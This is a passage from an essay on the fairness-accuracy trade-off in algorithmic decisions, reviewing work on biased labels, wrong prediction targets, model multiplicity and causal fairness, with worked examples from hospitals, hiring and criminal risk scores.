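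The proof needs strong assumptions. The groups must have equal base rates, the best rule must be equally accurate for both, the false labels must fall at random among the good Bs, and the Bs must be a small enough part of the data. If the Bs make up no more than a quarter of the data and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, equal opportunity recovers that rule unless every review is false. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates for some settings, such as crimes that two groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest one group far more.

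*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models. The extension applies only if the best available model is robust and satisfies the fairness rule, and the bias stays within certain limits. Designers who have only the biased data may be unable to tell whether these conditions hold.

Researchers can disagree about what a correction has fixed even in a simulation, where they know the truth. Wick and colleagues also tested selection bias, in which the training data contain too few positive cases from one group. They reported that a common reweighting method overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, while a model that enforced fairness on a separate set of unlabeled people stayed fair. But *How to be fair?* (2024) examines the same experiment and concludes that reweighting corrected selection bias but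 not label bias.

### A world without the trade-off

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) blame a different flaw for the trade-off. They assume that the labels are correct but that the inputs are noisier for a disadvantaged group, which makes suitable and unsuitable people in that group harder to tell apart.

In their example, suitable candidates from both groups average 4 on an exam. Unsuitable candidates average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The standard deviation around each average is 1, and half of each group is suitable. The most accurate cutoff is 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cutoffs, the employer rejects 2.3% of suitable privileged candidates and 6.7% of suitable disadvantaged ones.

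A cutoff of 2 for everyone would equalize those rates at 2.3%. But it would admit 16% of the unsuitable disadvantaged candidates, and accuracy for that group would fall from 93.3% to 90.9%. Dutta and colleagues describe an ideal dataset in which unsuitable candidates from both groups average 0. A cutoff of 2 is then the most accurate for both groups, so fairness does not reduce accuracy. They prove that such a dataset always exists, and argue that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal, unbiased data.

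The theorem doesn't justify this recommendation, because the fact that a rule would be best in some imaginable world is no evidence that it is best here. The employer has to hire actual people, and with a cutoff of 2 it would hire more unsuitable ones. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that more than one ideal dataset can fit the same facts, and suggest choosing the one closest to the real data. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't make the chosen dataset true.

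Their practical proposal, to collect more information, is more useful. They prove that a new fact about a group makes its suitable and unsuitable members easier to tell apart if and only if it adds information about suitability that the old facts did not provide. In their example, the employer adds a second exam on which suitable disadvantaged candidates average 2 and unsuitable ones average 1. With both exams, the employer could classify 92.7% of the group correctly instead of 90.9%, while keeping the false negative rate at 2.3%.

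### Predicting the wrong thing

Records can be correct and still measure the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors studied an algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed. *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) recounts that black patients tended to decline treatment more often than others, for financial and other reasons, so they had lower costs than white patients who were just as ill. As a result, the algorithm steered doctors toward offering black patients less care.

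Imagine 100 white and 100 black patients, with 30 seriously ill people in each group. All 30 of the ill white patients have high costs, but only 15 of the ill black patients do, because the other 15 went without treatment. A model that predicts high costs perfectly selects 30 white and 15 black patients, so its accuracy is 100% on costs and 92.5% on illness. A model that predicts illness perfectly selects 30 from each group, so its accuracy is 100% on illness and 92.5% on costs. Someone who graded both models on costs would conclude that treating the groups equally had lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

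The hospital's bills contain no mistakes, so checking them would not help. The hospital has to predict something other than costs. Bambauer and Zarsky, who are generally skeptical of claims that fairness involves no trade-offs, agree that designers could probably have fixed this algorithm without making it less fair in other ways. Whether a target is wrong depends on what the institution will use the prediction for. An insurer planning next year's budget, for example, does need to predict costs.

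In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft paper, the legal scholar Cofone (2025) argues that this gap between target and purpose is everywhere. An employer wants to know who will do good work but has no performance data on people it never hired, so it trains a model to find applicants who resemble past hires. A court wants to know who will reoffend but predicts who will be rearrested. Cofone cites estimates that black suspects are more than twice as likely as white suspects to be arrested, and others that put the gap between 9% and 22%.

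Sometimes a prediction helps cause the recorded outcome. The Chicago police had a list meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence. According to Cofone, officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects when shootings occurred, so it came to predict who would be arrested. An evaluation that counted those arrests as correct predictions would have overstated how well the list predicted violence.

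Designers often choose a poor target because they have more data for it. A company may have thousands of hiring records across all jobs but only a few dozen for the job it wants to fill. The larger set makes the model more accurate at predicting something the company cares about less. Cofone describes this as a separate trade-off between how well a model predicts its target and how well the target represents the goal.

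### Facts and actions left out

A model can also be unfair because its designers left out a fact. Bambauer and Zarsky describe an algorithm that recommended cesarean sections more often for black women. It left out marital status and insurance type, which correlate with how often vaginal births succeed. They think adding these facts might well have made its recommendations both more accurate and less biased, though possibly with some loss of privacy for patients.

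Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who decides which inputs a company may use, while the company chooses the algorithm. They prove that if the inputs are not group-skewed, banning group identity or any other informative input is always worse for the regulator than some other policy. For example, the regulator could do better by letting the company see a blurred version of the input.

The trade-off also depends on which actions are available, since a prediction is only useful if it might change what the institution does. Suppose a text message costs 10 cents, and sending one to a defendant who would otherwise forget a hearing saves the court $100. By the threshold formula, the court should text anyone whose chance of forgetting is above about one in a thousand. That is nearly everybody, so the court doesn't need a risk score and loses no accuracy by treating both groups alike. The trade-off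 returns if the court must also decide whom to jail.

### How large the trade-off is in practice

Even with the labels and target fixed, the loss of accuracy may be small. Carnegie Mellon researchers Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested the supposed trade-off in public policy problems and found it negligible. "You can actually get both," one of them said in IET's *Machine learning decisions can be made both fair and accurate*.

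The arithmetic of the false records helps explain how this could happen. Suppose a fairness rule makes a court stop flagging 100 defendants whose real risk is 52%. About 48 of them would have stayed out of trouble and 52 would not, so the rule adds about 4 mistakes overall. If the court handles 10,000 defendants, its accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points. If the 100 defendants' risk had been 80%, the rule would have added about 60 mistakes. A fairness rule therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when designers can satisfy it by changing decisions about people near the threshold, and the loss grows as they have to change decisions about people further from it.

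For a similar reason, designers can often choose between several models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Cofone draws on work by Emily Black and her co-authors, who argue that designers can usually find a model that discriminates less than the original without difficulty, even though the least discriminatory model is hard to find. If such models are common, an employer in a disparate impact case can't assume that its own model was the only accurate one.

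In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) disagree with studies that report no trade-off. They observe that these studies often define fairness as calibration or equalized odds, which may reduce accuracy very little where predictions are already good. A different definition of fairness might reduce it more.

They define fairness in terms of causes. A person's sex might be linked to their salary in three ways. The effect can be direct, as when an employer pays men more for the same work, or indirect, through things like education, family status and type of job. The link can also be "spurious", arising through facts such as age or nationality that sex does not influence. Designers decide which of these links are unfair and train a model whose predictions leave them out. They can then compare how much the gap between groups shrinks with how much the error grows.

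Suppose half of a company's workers are men, and men earn $4,000 more than women with the same education and job. A model that leaves out this direct effect predicts women's pay as well as before and puts men's pay $4,000 too low. In thousands of dollars, if α is the direct effect:

**increase in mean squared error = α²/2 = 4²/2 = 8**

The gap between the predictions for men and women shrinks by $4,000. The size of the loss depends partly on how the designers remove the effect. If they also add $2,000 to every prediction, the predictions are $2,000 too high for women and $2,000 too low for men, and the error increases by only 4.

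Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to 2018 American census data, imagining that the government wanted to set salaries for new employees. None of the three links between sex and salary reduced the error when removed. Removing the indirect effect increased the error most. Removing the direct effect gave the best trade-off, since it narrowed the gap substantially with only a small loss of accuracy. After similar analyses of COMPAS and a set of credit data, they concluded that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension."

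Their results are a good reason not to expect fairness without some loss of accuracy when the labels and target stay fixed. They are much weaker evidence against the argument from framing, because the census example has the problem that argument describes. The government wants to decide what to pay people, but the model predicts what employers have paid them. If men earn $4,000 more because of discrimination, removing the direct effect from the model brings its estimates closer to fair salaries, even though it predicts past salaries less accurately.

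### Is the trade-off a myth?

Some critics think research on the trade-off starts from the wrong assumptions. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams observe that researchers carefully state the mathematical assumptions behind their proofs but not the moral ones. Two of these unstated assumptions are that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed and that mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness. A study that begins by looking for the best balance between a fairness score and an accuracy score relies on both assumptions.

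This is a fair criticism of how researchers present their results, but it doesn't make the results false. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured a real loss for the policies they compared in Broward County. Someone who rejects their assumptions still has to show what would change under better ones.

Cofone goes further and calls the general trade-off a myth. He argues that fairness must reduce accuracy only if three conditions hold together: the measure of fairness does not itself refer to accuracy, the target closely tracks what the institution cares about, and the target is unbiased. His example of a model that could meet all three is one that detects skin cancer. Biopsies give reliable labels, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. Demographic parity would force the model to miss cancers in lighter-skinned patients or order needless biopsies for darker-skinned ones.

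Cofone is right that nobody has shown a trade-off for every model and every kind of fairness. But the three conditions are too strict, and the one about fairness measures is mistaken. Equalized odds can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone says it can't because it is defined by error rates. It requires two groups to have equal error rates but doesn't require those rates to be low. Equalizing them in Hellman's disease test lowered accuracy by about 12 points, even though the labels were correct.

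Bias in the target doesn't rule out a trade-off either. The west side's records were biased, and the city still lost real accuracy when it dropped 20 people at random. Cofone concedes in a footnote that a fairness rule may correct too much or too little, depending on the size of the bias. Estimates of the racial gap in arrests range from 9% to more than double, so designers have little basis for choosing the right correction. Anyone claiming that fairness will improve or reduce accuracy needs evidence about the size and pattern of the bias.

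Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai examine COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2025) and report that the data contain racial bias, which models such as COMPAS make worse. They also argue that fairness rules can correct distortions in the rearrest records, and so need not make predictions of actual reoffending less accurate. This claim is more modest and more plausible than calling the trade-off a myth. But the COMPAS data contain arrests and not undetected crimes, so any estimate of how accurately a model predicts actual reoffending must rest partly on assumptions about how the police missed those crimes.

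### A better problem can have its own trade-off

Correcting the target changes the conflict between fairness and accuracy, but may not make it smaller. Suppose that in the hospital example 40 black and 30 white patients are seriously ill, and that half of the ill black patients have low costs. A perfect model of costs would select 20 black and 30 white patients, while a perfect model of illness would select 40 and 30. The gap is ten people in both cases, so demographic parity would force at least ten mistakes with either target. But when the target is illness, parity could deprive ill black patients of care.

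False records can even hide a trade-off. Suppose 50 people from the west side and 40 from the east side reoffend, but the police overlook 10 of those in the west. The records then show 40 in each group, so a model could apparently satisfy demographic parity without making any mistakes. In fact, any model with demographic parity must make at least 10. The third step of the argument therefore holds for some problems but not others.

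Bambauer and Zarsky think conflicts between different kinds of fairness are inevitable, because they count accuracy, equal treatment, privacy and openness as parts of fairness. They imagine a court choosing between three risk scores. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overestimates the risk of black and male defendants. Option B is equally accurate for every group but slightly less accurate overall. Option C is as accurate as A and as equal across groups as B, but uses much more sensitive personal data. Someone who considered only accuracy and equality would conclude that C solves the problem.

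Bambauer and Zarsky complain that regulators list these values without ranking them, and then criticize companies for neglecting whichever one a system serves least well. One of their examples is a lender that charged graduates of Howard University, a historically black university, more than graduates of New York University. An advocacy group found this by submitting three fictional applications. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether graduates of a mostly white university with similar admissions and career prospects would have paid the same as Howard graduates, and whether the lender overestimated black borrowers' risk. Without answers, a regulator can't tell whether a fairer model would have been less accurate.

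Where the law sets no priority, Bambauer and Zarsky propose calling an algorithm "fair enough" if its developers have made these trade-offs deliberately and carefully. But the trade-offs are inevitable only in systems that are already as good as they can be, and the property tax simulations suggest that many are not. The standard would also be too lenient if developers could meet it by thinking hard about the wrong question, such as how much accuracy in predicting medical costs to give up. Bambauer and Zarsky can avoid this because they treat a badly chosen goal as itself unfair, so a developer would have to justify the goal before weighing anything against it.

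### Who pays for the correction

Even when a better target removes the trade-off without reducing accuracy, some people may lose. In the version of the hospital example with 30 ill people in each group, if the care program had only 45 places, the cost model would give 30 to white patients and 15 to black patients. If the hospital instead predicted illness and drew lots among the 60 ill patients, each group could expect 22 or 23 places. Both methods would leave out 15 ill patients, so accuracy about illness would be 92.5% either way, but predicting illness would bring the false negative rate to about 25% in both groups. However, 7 or 8 ill white patients would lose places they would have had under the cost model. They weren't entitled to those places ahead of equally ill black patients, so this seems no reason to keep the cost model.

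Collecting better data also has drawbacks, as Bambauer and Zarsky's Option C illustrates. Dutta and colleagues reply that in hiring, lending and medicine, people usually want to provide more information. An applicant would rather have an interview than be rejected based on a résumé, and a patient in pain would rather have more tests than be sent home. They add that institutions can collect the extra information about everyone, so that no group has to do more than another. They limit this reply to people who are seeking something, so it does not cover defendants.

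### When nobody knows the true labels

The hardest objection is that institutions often can't observe the truth they would need to test the argument. Measured against the city's records, the model that was right about everyone and the model that dropped 20 west siders at random both scored 90%. The city couldn't have learned from those records that the first would raise its real accuracy by ten points and the second would lower it by three.

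This lets both sides of the debate assume what they want to prove. A county that trusts its arrest records will find that fairness reduces accuracy, while a critic who assumes that both groups offend at the same rate will find that it doesn't. Dutta and colleagues' theorem guarantees that there is some ideal dataset that fits the critic's conclusion. Wick and colleagues openly leave the choice of assumption to the practitioner, but someone who has only the biased records may have no good way to choose.

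An institution can sometimes check how well its records match the facts. The city doesn't need to correct all of its records, because it only needs to know whether more than half of the people a fairer model would stop flagging were innocent. It could have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of those 20 cases. A hospital can examine some patients whose costs are low, and an employer can ask a second manager to review the same work without knowing who did it. These checks will miss any prejudices that the second reviewers share with the first.

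Arrests are harder to check than medical costs. Reviewers can look for weak evidence in the cases the police recorded, but a crime that nobody reported has no file. Surveys of victims can suggest how often crimes go unrecorded in a neighborhood, but not which defendants committed them. A county might therefore learn roughly how biased its records are and still not know whether a particular fairness rule would make its decisions about individual defendants more accurate.
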